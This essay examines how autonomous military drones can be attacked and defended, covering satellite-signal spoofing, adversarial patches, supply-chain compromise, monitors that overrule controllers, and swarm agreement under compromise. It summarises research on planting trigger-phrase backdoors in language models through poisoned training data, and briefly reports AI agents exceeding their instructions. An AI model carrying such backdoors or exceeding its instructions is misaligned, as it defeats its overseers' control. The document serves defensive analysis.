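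Directional antennas can reject false signals because genuine ones come from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones usually come from a few places near the ground. The receiver compares what several small antennas pick up and cancels whatever arrives from a suspicious direction. In the simplest design, n antennas can block at most n − 1 directions, so eight antennas can handle at most seven transmitters. Blocking a direction also blocks the signal from any real satellite there. Ukrainian forces found such antennas, made in China, in Russian weapons in late 2024, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russian ballistic missiles*. The makers of Lima responded with a new version, and Russia then added more antennas. A navigation specialist quoted by ERR expects such antennas to defeat the Russian transmitters eventually, but says they are still expensive.

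Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. The drone measures its own acceleration and rotation and adds up the movements to work out where it is, but small errors add up too. According to the Politico article, Russian long-range missiles drift about 2 km for every 100 km flown without satellites. At that rate, the error is about 200 metres after 10 km, and after 500 km it is about 10 km, which is too large to hit a building.

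Visual navigation can correct this drift by matching camera pictures to stored images of the ground. It works poorly over water, in cloud or after snow has changed the landscape. ERR relays a report that Ukraine has systems that attack targets nearly 500 km away using cameras and terrain recognition, but an executive at Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, said in the Fakti.bg article that AI was not yet reliable enough to navigate over long distances. Both could be right if only a small share of the drones reach their targets.

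A drone that carries several of these systems can compare them. Suppose its inertial position is accurate to within 2% of the distance flown since the last trusted correction. After 100 km without one, any satellite position more than 2 km from the inertial position is suspect, so an intruder can move the drone by up to 2 km without being detected. If the camera corrects the inertial position every 10 km, that limit falls to 200 metres. When two instruments disagree, a third can help show which is wrong, but it adds weight, power consumption and expense to an aircraft that may fly only once.

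### Fooling the camera

An enemy can mislead a machine controller that finds its own targets by altering the scene it observes. The oldest method is to use decoys. Suppose a drone sees one real launcher and four good dummies. If its software cannot tell them apart, it will hit the real one 20% of the time. A pilot who recognised each dummy with a probability of one half and chose at random among the remaining targets would hit the real one about 39% of the time. Armies fooled pilots with dummies long before anyone used image recognition, so people and machines differ only in how easily decoys fool them, and a well-trained program could do better than a tired pilot.

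Patterns designed to confuse software are a newer method. An image recogniser adds up evidence from thousands of pixels to produce a score, such as how much the picture looks like a truck. In a simplified case, a small change in the brightness of any one pixel can move the score up or down by 0.001. Random noise in 10,000 pixels typically moves the score by only about 0.1, because the effects mostly cancel out. Someone who knows the software can choose the direction of every change so that the effects add up and the score moves by 10, though a person looking at the picture might see no difference.

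A physical pattern on a truck's roof covers only part of the camera image, so it has to change that part a lot. It also has to still work after printing, in changing light and from different camera angles. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work on these problems. Researchers have shown that printed patterns can hide objects from detection software or change what it reports, and some have extended the attack to software that tracks objects from frame to frame. One group put the pattern on the background instead of the vehicle and looked for the best balance between its effect and size.

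The best-known success rate outside a laboratory comes from a 2018 test in which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A recognition program classified the sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. The researchers had full access to the program while they designed the stickers, and a car approaching a sign has a much more predictable view than a drone does.

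Fooling a machine may not require any knowledge of its software. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a system to recognise Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would surely have noticed the box, but the system had learned to recognise walking Marines and failed to detect those who moved differently or disguised themselves.

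Little is known about whether an enemy could do this reliably in combat. DARPA says most demonstrated attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the software. In March 2025 the agency asked industry for help with SABER, a programme meant to build a team that attacks American battlefield AI in realistic tests. It covers ground and air autonomy, and the attacks of interest include printed patches and stealing a model, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). Bidders asked whether language models were included, and DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the focus was on programs that classify what they sense. That seems a sensible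 place to start, because those programs pick out the targets.

Engineers can train software on examples of misleading patterns, but this works best against patterns like the ones in training. They can also add an infrared camera or radar and make the drone attack only if both sensors agree. If the sensors err independently, a dummy that fools the camera 60% of the time and the infrared sensor 20% of the time fools both only 12% of the time. But if each sensor recognises a real target 90% of the time, both recognise it only 81% of the time. The dummy's owner may also, for a little more money, add a heater to fool the infrared sensor.

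### What changes when the operator leaves

Autonomy changes the enemy's opportunities unevenly, and much depends on whether the drone keeps a link.

| Attack | Remote control | Autonomy with a link | Autonomy without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping on the video | Possible unless encrypted | Possible if the drone sends video | No video to intercept |
| Jamming the link | Usually ends the attack | Blocks reports and recall | No effect |
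| Forging commands | Can give full control if the drone does not authenticate them | Limited to the commands it accepts | Not possible by radio |
| Forging navigation signals | The pilot may notice from the video | A supervisor may notice | Other sensors must notice |
| Decoys and misleading patterns | Must fool the pilot | Must fool the software and any supervisor | Must fool only the software |

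Ukrainian forces detect ordinary Molniya drones partly by their radio signals, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that this does not work on the autonomous version, which the forces had to shoot down.

Misleading the sensors gives an enemy less control than forging commands would. He has to set up decoys in advance and cannot redirect the drone once it has picked one. But he can decide where it strikes, and he might put a decoy where an explosion would embarrass the drone's owner. A pattern that made the drone mistake a civilian bus for a missile launcher would be even worse.

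The radio link let the safety pilot in Texas save the drone. The false satellite signal misled the receiver and the autopilot, but the pilot saw from the ground that the drone was falling and took control with a radio that the autopilot could not override. To pull out of the dive by itself, an autonomous drone without a link would have needed another sensor and software that gave that sensor priority over the satellite signal.

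## Hijacking through software, updates and training data

A jammer or a false satellite signal affects only the aircraft within its range, but an intruder can change an aircraft's software wherever it is, even in storage months before a war. The changed software then flies the aircraft as the intruder intends.

### One flaw in a thousand aircraft

An enemy that wants to take over crewed aircraft has to persuade their crews one at a time. By most published accounts, Israeli intelligence spent years looking for an Iraqi pilot who would defect with his MiG-21 fighter. Munir Redfa did so in August 1966, which gave Israel only one aircraft. Each approach also risks exposure, because a pilot who refuses can report it.

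A flaw in one vehicle's software is a problem for every vehicle that shares it. In 2015 two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and eventually disabled its transmission. They demonstrated the attack on one car, but it led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) recount in *The HACMS program*.

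Disloyal crews and a flaw shared across an autonomous fleet can cause the same average loss. If an enemy has an independent 1% chance of turning each of 1,000 crews, he gains ten aircraft on average, and his chance of gaining 30 or more is below one in a million. If he instead has a 1% chance of finding a shared flaw that gives him all 1,000 aircraft, he also gains ten on average. But an air force that could keep fighting after losing ten aircraft could not do so after losing all 1,000.

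Crewed aircraft also share software flaws. In many modern jets, the pilot's stick only sends signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Removing the crew removes people who might notice a problem, and it gives the software decisions the crew used to make, so an intruder who controls the software controls more. The intruder still has to reach the machines, though. Some will be switched off or running an older version, and the first attack may alert the owner, who can then repair the whole fleet with one update.

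### From the developer to the vehicle

An intruder can interfere at several points between the people who write the software and the vehicle that runs it.

| Where he gets in | What he can change | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's computers | The source code, or the tools that turn it into a working program | A hidden flaw in every copy, which the developer unknowingly approves |
| Training data | The examples from which a model learns | Hidden behaviour in every copy of that model |
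| Finished model | The numbers that determine its decisions | The same, with more control over the result; if he only steals a copy, he can look for weaknesses in private |
| Update server | The files that vehicles download | Every vehicle that does not check its updates |
| Vehicle or maintenance computer | The software on one vehicle, or on each one the computer services | One machine, or one unit's machines |

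A maintenance computer can spread an attack without any radio link. Fisher and colleagues describe research from 2011 in which a virus on a repair shop's diagnostic computer infected the cars that mechanics plugged into it and gave the researchers control of them.

Attacks further up the path have happened outside the laboratory. In 2020 investigators found hidden code in an update to Orion, a network management program from the American company SolarWinds. Intruders had got into the company's development process, so the update carried a valid company signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe by sending commands that overwrote part of their memory. They did not hijack the modems, but the attack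 shows how many machines intruders can reach through one management system within hours.

Developers also use AI to write code. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September treats this code as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and important datasets they used. If tampering is discovered, those records could help a team find the affected programs.

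MeriTalk reports that the same instruction makes reusing existing software the default. Reuse can reduce the number of flaws but make each one affect more programmes. If ten programmes each write their own component, with a 20% chance of a serious flaw, an average of two will be vulnerable, and all ten almost never will be. If they share one component and careful review halves the chance of a flaw, the average falls to one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten are vulnerable.

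### Poisoned training data

Machine controllers usually learn to recognise targets from examples. An intruder can poison this training data by adding examples that teach the model a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. This lets the intruder create the weakness he wants, whereas misleading patterns on a truck's roof exploit weaknesses the model already has.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

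With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The poison made up 420,000 of their 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data. A share of 0.1%, for example, would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest models.

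Souly and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, in which developers give a finished model extra training for a particular job. They taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning is closer to what a military might do if it bought a commercial model and trained it further on its own data.

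A drone's target recogniser differs greatly from these models. Anyone can publish text on the web and hope that a language model learns from it, but an army or its contractor collects and labels pictures of tanks. An intruder would need access to that collection, perhaps through a contractor's employee. A recogniser is also a different and usually much smaller kind of model, so the figure of 250 may not apply. Ignoring every truck with a certain mark is also a more complex behaviour than writing gibberish. No one seems to have publicly reported the poisoning of a fielded weapon's model.

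If someone did plant a backdoor, ordinary testing would probably miss it, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a billion, a test with a million pictures has a 0.1% chance of including it. Further training on clean data may help. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, such training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

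### What tests of weapons have found

Most published evidence on weapon security concerns ordinary software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017 found flaws that could endanger the mission in nearly all the major weapons under development. A team of two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on users' screens with instructions to insert two quarters to continue.

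The operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. When another team made a system restart, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test the alarm detected the intruders, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. These cases are evidence against relying on a crew to defend against hacking, though a pilot would probably notice an aircraft turning the wrong way sooner than a technician would notice an odd entry in a log.

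One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the testers used unfixed flaws to take control again.

Some programme officials objected that the testers got more information than an enemy would have. Testing organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy would have more time than the testers. One team had only 41 hours with the system it tested, while an enemy could spend years on it. The weapons were still in development, so engineers may have fixed many of the flaws before troops received the weapons.

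The newest official figures come from the Pentagon's operational test office, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face, and found that six could, two partly could and four could not. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) had passed. The rise to 50% may reflect a real improvement, but if the true pass rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass by chance about one time in eight.

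The office also recommends testing the security of software factories and supply chains, where one intrusion could affect several weapons. But it may struggle to oversee more work. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 constrain "the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide.

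### The Army's warning about its own network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new system for sharing data among soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. An intruder in such a system could alter the target positions that a drone receives, so he might not need to alter the drone's software.

Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including the American data software company Palantir. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that Anduril boasted that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo that called the prototype "very high risk". Mike Stone of Reuters quotes the memo's statement that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". The memo also warned that the Army could not control who saw which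 data or see what users were doing.

The Army replied that it had mitigated several of the risks, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril told Reuters that the memo described an outdated state of the programme, according to Stone. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of the coverage by Particle.news, adds that the Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most problems had taken days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work.

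These replies are plausible, since an early prototype is bound to have flaws and a review is supposed to find them. But they come from the organisations that build and buy the system, and no independent test of the repairs seems to be public. If a system doesn't record what its users do, investigators can't tell from its records whether an intruder got in before the repair.

Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes a speaker who argued that people should raise such concerns in a discussion, not a memo. A conversation may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but a written record lets someone else check that the repair happened. Such a record would have helped the programme that fixed one flaw in 20. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the shared data layer as the system moved beyond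 the prototype.

### The helicopter with attackers on board

In 2012 DARPA began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), the best-documented attempt to build vehicles that resist hijacking. The programme used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program has certain properties. A computer can usually check each step of these proofs.

The programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks with several ordinary vehicles, including their documents and source code. Fisher and colleagues, who describe the programme from DARPA's side, report that the attackers found serious flaws in every vehicle. They connected to a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, while it was flying, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes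 another attack, in which the attackers got in through the camera. The radio link had strong encryption, but they overwrote its keys from inside the drone and flew it to their own base.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about it:

- It has none of the memory errors that intruders commonly use to run their own code.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks proof of who sent it.
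- Every genuine, well-formed message that reaches it eventually takes effect.

The second and third properties correspond to the "never" and "always" of nuclear command, at least for messages that jamming doesn't block. The attackers got another six weeks and all the new source code but failed to break in.

Rewriting all the software on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, would have been impractical. HACMS instead separated the helicopter's computing tasks using seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices other programs may use. An intruder who takes over an ordinary kernel usually controls the whole computer. The developers of seL4 proved that its code does what its specification requires and that it can keep programs isolated from one another.

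One compartment of the mission computer held the critical software, including the code for communicating with the ground station. The other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unproved camera program. The researchers gave the attackers full administrator rights in the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in. After six weeks the attackers had not escaped from that compartment or disturbed the flight controls. They also attacked the quadcopter in mid-flight with the same access and destroyed the camera program, but the drone flew on normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled with the new software.

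One team's failed attack is limited evidence, though the attackers had more access than most enemies would. In August 2021 DARPA also invited hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, to attack the quadcopter. Gernot (2021), writing for the group behind seL4, reports that they failed too. DARPA (2025) says its exercises did identify weaknesses that engineers could then address.

Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* reports that HACMS used seL4 on a ground robot and an autonomous heavy transporter as well as on aircraft. The Air Force has since planned to test such software on Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*.

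### What a proof covers

Proofs take a lot of work. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. The code took two person-years and the proof another 11, not counting time spent improving the tools. At that rate, proving the 100,000 lines of flight-critical software that engineers changed on the X-62A would take 110 person-years. Other methods take less work but prove less. A supporter of formal methods told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they recover much of their cost because programmers spend less time looking for errors.

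A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and, in its first tests, that the attackers could not touch the vehicle. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but only in its unproved front end and its description of the hardware. His testing program ran for six years of computer time without finding any in the part that the proof covered.

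Nobody can yet prove that a learned model correctly recognises targets, because the proof would have to show that the model meets an exact specification. People could write such a specification for seL4, though it is long, but no one has written a mathematical rule for which arrangements of pixels show an enemy tank. If such a rule existed, there would be little need to train a model.

Checking every possible picture is impossible in practice. An image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Researchers can prove narrower properties of some models, for example that no slight change in brightness will alter the answer for a particular picture. Such a proof does not show that the answer is right, or that the model will get the next picture right.

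### Monitors that overrule the controller

Engineers can instead put a small, proved program between the unproved model and the controls. HACMS gave its aircraft a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the vehicle inside a set area. On the helicopter, seL4 protected the monitor from tampering. The final demonstration included malicious software introduced by a disloyal maintenance worker and malicious software preinstalled on a camera. Neither could make the helicopter leave its area.

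A monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches the boundary. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 50 metres a second, and able to turn at 2 g, needs about 150 metres to turn away. If the monitor takes a second to react, it has to step in 200 metres from the boundary. If the aircraft's estimated position may also be off by 200 metres, the margin has to be 400 metres. In a valley one kilometre wide, a margin of 400 metres on each side leaves the aircraft a strip of 200 metres to search.

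The monitor also needs its own way of knowing where it is, or a false navigation signal will mislead it along with the controller.

A monitor works best with simple rules. It could enforce the area and time limits that the Department of Defense requires, or a maximum number of shots, even if an intruder had taken over the model. But the model could still pick the wrong target within those limits. A second recognition model could check the first one's choice, though nobody could prove that model correct either, and the two might make the same mistake if they had learned from the same poisoned images.

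In 2026, AI developers reported that some agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had gone beyond their instructions, although no intruder was involved. A machine controller that did this would pass every check on who sent its orders, but a monitor could still keep it within its assigned area and time limit.

### Updates that arrive in time

If the manufacturer signs its updates digitally, as a commander can sign orders, an intruder on the update server can't install his own program. He could still send an old, genuine update whose flaws he knows, so each update needs a version number, and the vehicle must refuse any number lower than the one it already has. He could also withhold updates, which a supplier may be able to do lawfully.

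The Orion attack got past this defence because a signature proves only who signed. As a further check, two organisations can build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. A difference may mean someone has tampered with one of the builds. If an intruder has altered the source code, both builds will contain the change, and only a careful reviewer is likely to find it.

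A force can also try an update on a few machines first. If a bad update gives each drone a 10% chance of failing during a week-long trial, testing 20 drones gives an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the trial won't expose hidden code set to activate on a later date.

Known flaws remain in a weapon while the update that fixes them is being tested. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing one could take months. A faulty update to a missile could be catastrophic, so skipping the tests is riskier than it would be for an email system. If an army installs updates within days, as drone units in Ukraine may have to, it fixes known flaws sooner but has less time to find any that an attacker has planted.

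Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular bases. Uncrewed jets kept in storage to save fuel would also need updates while in storage, or they would go into a war with every flaw that engineers had found in the meantime. An intruder could also get in through the laptop or memory stick used to install those updates.

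## Spreading control among many machines

Proofs, monitors and signed updates make each machine harder to take over. A force can also assume that an intruder will take over some of its machines, and arrange control so that the others can carry on. It then has no single point of failure, a part whose loss would stop the whole force. People who promise this often call it decentralisation, a word they use for three different arrangements.

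### One operator, a swarm, or free units

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The fleet can keep operating after losing some vehicles, but control is more concentrated than when each drone had its own pilot, so an intruder who breaks into the operator's station may take over the whole fleet.

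In a swarm, the operator only sets the task. If no vehicle has a special role, the swarm can still finish the task after losing any of its vehicles or its contact with the operator.

Mission command is a much older idea that armies developed for people. A commander tells a unit what to achieve and why, and the unit chooses how. Units that already have their orders can therefore keep operating if an enemy destroys the headquarters.

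| | Who decides during the mission | If the control station fails | What can still disable everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many vehicles, one controller | The operator and the station's software | The whole fleet loses direction | The station |
| Vehicles that coordinate among themselves | The vehicles, by exchanging messages | The swarm carries on with its task | A flaw in the shared software, or jamming between the vehicles |
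| Mission command | Each unit, within its orders | Units carry on with their last orders | A bad or forged order at the start |

Only the swarm and mission command remove the control station as a single point of failure, and only after somebody has given the order.

### How drones divide their work

A common method is an auction. If a scout drone finds one truck to the north and another to the south, it broadcasts their positions. Each attack drone calculates how long it would take to reach each truck and broadcasts the times as its bids. Every drone then applies the same rule to the same list of bids, for example that the drone that can reach a truck soonest gets it, so they all reach the same assignment without a leader. If one crashes, its messages stop and the others run the auction again. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer also changes the drones' roles when one fails or loses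 power, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

The auction works only if all the drones have the same list. An intruder who controls one drone can make it claim the north truck in its messages to drone A and the south truck in its messages to drone B. A and B each leave a truck to the compromised drone, and both trucks escape.

A and B could compare what they heard, but the compromised drone can also send false reports about what others said. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease (1982) worked out when a group can still agree under these conditions. One member gives an order, and up to f members, possibly including the one giving the order, may send any messages. All the sound members must take the same action, and if the member giving the order is sound, they must follow its order. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if the group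 has at least 3f + 1 members.

A group of three drones therefore can't tolerate even one compromised member. Suppose the leader tells drone A to attack, but drone B reports that the leader told it to turn back. A can't tell whether the leader sent conflicting orders or B is misreporting, because it receives the same messages in both cases. A has to attack in case the leader is sound. But if the leader is compromised and sent conflicting orders, B turns back for the same reason, and the two sound drones do different things.

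Adding a fourth drone solves this. The leader sends its order to the other three, each repeats what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions it now has. If one of the three misreports, the other two each still have two correct versions and one false one. If the leader sent conflicting orders, the other three all have the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

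By the same formula, ten drones can tolerate three compromised ones. The original method takes four rounds and 3,609 messages to agree on a single order, compared with nine messages for a group of four. Later methods need far fewer messages. Jamming also makes agreement harder, because an uncompromised drone whose messages are blocked counts towards the three.

If the leader signs its orders digitally, B can't invent one. If the leader signs both "attack" and "turn back", A and B can exchange their copies, see that the leader is compromised, and both follow a default rule such as turning back. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that with signed messages, the sound members can agree no matter how many others are faulty.

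But a signed message can still be false. A compromised scout could sign a report that a bus is a tank, and the rest of the swarm would then agree on the wrong target. A compromised drone could also sign a bid of one second for every truck, win every auction, and then not attack any of the trucks. To catch false messages, the swarm has to check them against other evidence, such as a second drone's camera or the bidder's known position.

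### Ten drones and one flaw

A swarm that tolerates three compromised drones is safe only if an intruder is unlikely to take over a fourth. If he has an independent 5% chance of taking over each of ten drones, he has about a 0.1% chance of taking over more than three. If all ten run the same software, and he has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in it that lets him take over any of them, he has a 5% chance of taking over all ten, which is about 50 times as high. Adding a thousand more drones with the same software would not reduce that chance.

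Using software from several suppliers can help, but the result depends on how the force divides the drones among them. In this table, each supplier's software independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the intruder can use.

| Suppliers | Drones from each | Chance that the intruder gets more than three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.4% |
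| 5 | 2 each | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1 each | 0.1% |

Two suppliers are worse than one by this measure, because the intruder gets two chances to take over five drones. Losing five is still better than losing ten if the other five can fight alone. Four suppliers are slightly better than five. In both cases the intruder needs flaws from two suppliers, but there are only six pairs among four suppliers and ten among five.

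Separate suppliers may also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Drone makers may share components as well. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the progress of swarming partly to open-source autopilot software such as PX4 and to Nvidia's processors.

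The Pentagon's programme for testing mixed drone swarms, Swarm Forge, asked companies for swarms that combine control software from several vendors and use decentralised control to avoid single points of failure, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). But the drones still have to exchange messages, so a flaw in their common message system could affect every vendor's aircraft.

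### Swarms in tests and in combat

In late 2016 the Pentagon released about 100 small Perdix drones from fighter jets in flight. It said the drones had no leader, made decisions collectively and flew in formation. They carried no weapons.

Much of what people have called a swarm since then involved less coordination. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word for large Russian Shahed attacks. RUSI calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bombers with 117 drones, "swarm-like", but by Ukraine's account each drone had its own pilot. RUSI thinks "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better than "swarm". Even that is an advance, since a 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, while RUSI says 100 is possible today.

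Swarmer's software is the strongest candidate for real coordination between drones in combat. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, an operator marks the area to attack, a scout drone maps a route to the Russian position, and two armed drones coordinate which of them attacks and when. DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces first used the system to lay mines and have tested it with up to 25 drones.

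Larger groups put more strain on the radio network. Firstpost reports that early versions overloaded it because the drones exchanged too much data. If every drone reports separately to every other drone, three drones send six message streams, 25 send 600 and 100 send 9,900.

Reports differ on how much Ukraine uses such swarms. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says that soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software and that it had cut the people needed for a mission from nine to three. But Euromaidan Press counts just over a hundred swarm missions, so most of the 70,000 were probably something simpler. Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that some outlets describe the swarms as still in testing and others as in regular use, and RUSI says that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale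 in Ukraine. These accounts could all be true if a few units use swarms regularly. A hundred missions with three drones each would take about 300 drones, while Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month.

American claims have gone beyond what the tests showed. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, against inflatable tanks. Defense and Munitions reports that the drone company Auterion called this a "true one-to-many lethal strike" and said that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". The explosions were real, but DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that a defence official would not say whether or how the drones used AI.

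One of the four drones also acted as leader, guiding the other three, which brings back a single point of failure if they can't continue without it. If each drone had a 20% chance of being lost on the way, an average of 2.4 of the three attack drones would arrive flying independently, but only 1.9 if they all needed the leader.

The Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for Swarm Forge's next big test, in June (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Some of the companies came only to observe. The rules required swarms of at least four drones. Lockheed Martin says the test showed that its software could both attack and defend, but no independent account of the results seems to be public.

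The British Army's experiments have been more modest. Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, reports eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, meant for work such as reconnaissance. Australian, American and British soldiers tested swarms on Salisbury Plain this year. One of the soldiers, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the drones used "a pretty simple AI software" to divide up their search area.

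There is less evidence about Chinese swarms. RUSI points out that people sometimes base their visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan on light shows, in which each drone follows a prewritten flight plan. In 2020 a Chinese state institute released video of a truck firing small attack drones from a bank of tubes. The video showed that the truck could launch many drones quickly, but not that the drones coordinated.

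### Delta and the American systems

Armies also need software to connect their drones, sensors and units, and Ukraine and the United States took opposite approaches to building it. CSIS traces Ukraine's system, Delta, to a digital map that volunteers drew in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas. As front-line units needed them, its developers added functions such as keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, and sharing live video. Delta connected to modern drones and sensors first and to NATO's older systems later. It now has to handle around 400 types of drone.

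The Pentagon started with a plan to connect all its forces, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which it describes as "a concept, architecture, and approach". In March 2026 it effectively made the Maven Smart System, a program for intelligence and targeting, the core of this plan. The services are still building their own systems, including the Army's NGC2, whose prototype was the subject of the "very high risk" memo. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta, by contrast, puts every drone, sensor and weapon into a single network. In May the Army brought manufacturers together at Fort Carson to make their systems exchange data.

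New American projects also tend to start with senior officials. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, Hegseth launched Swarm Forge by memo in January 2026, along with Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for managing battles. But Swarm Forge pairs engineers with elite units, so some of the people who will use the drones have early input.

CSIS thinks Delta works well because it grew out of what soldiers asked for. That is plausible, but a peacetime army would find this approach hard to copy because its soldiers don't discover within days which tools fail in combat. A system shaped by front-line units can also centralise control of the drones just as much as one ordered by a headquarters.

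Delta is an attractive target because it connects so much. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that Delta's users were receiving messages with fake security certificates that installed malicious software. The separate American systems have an accidental advantage here, since an intruder in the Navy's system doesn't automatically reach the Army's. But that is a poor reason to keep them separate, because each system needs its own defenders, and units that cannot see each other's drones may shoot them down.

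### Orders instead of supervision

The Prussian army developed mission command in the nineteenth century, and NATO later adopted it as its overall approach to command. Under this approach, the commander sets limits and expects subordinates to adapt their methods when circumstances change.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose treating machines in a similar way. They contrast this with "meaningful human control", a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons, which they define as an operator directly overseeing a system's actions and being able to intervene. They argue that such close supervision loses much of the benefit of autonomy, and that the constant link it needs gives an enemy more to attack. Under meaningful human command, people would test and certify in advance how the machine behaves within set limits. The commander would then give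 it a purpose and constraints, and the machine would choose the method. It could also divide its task and pass parts to other machines.

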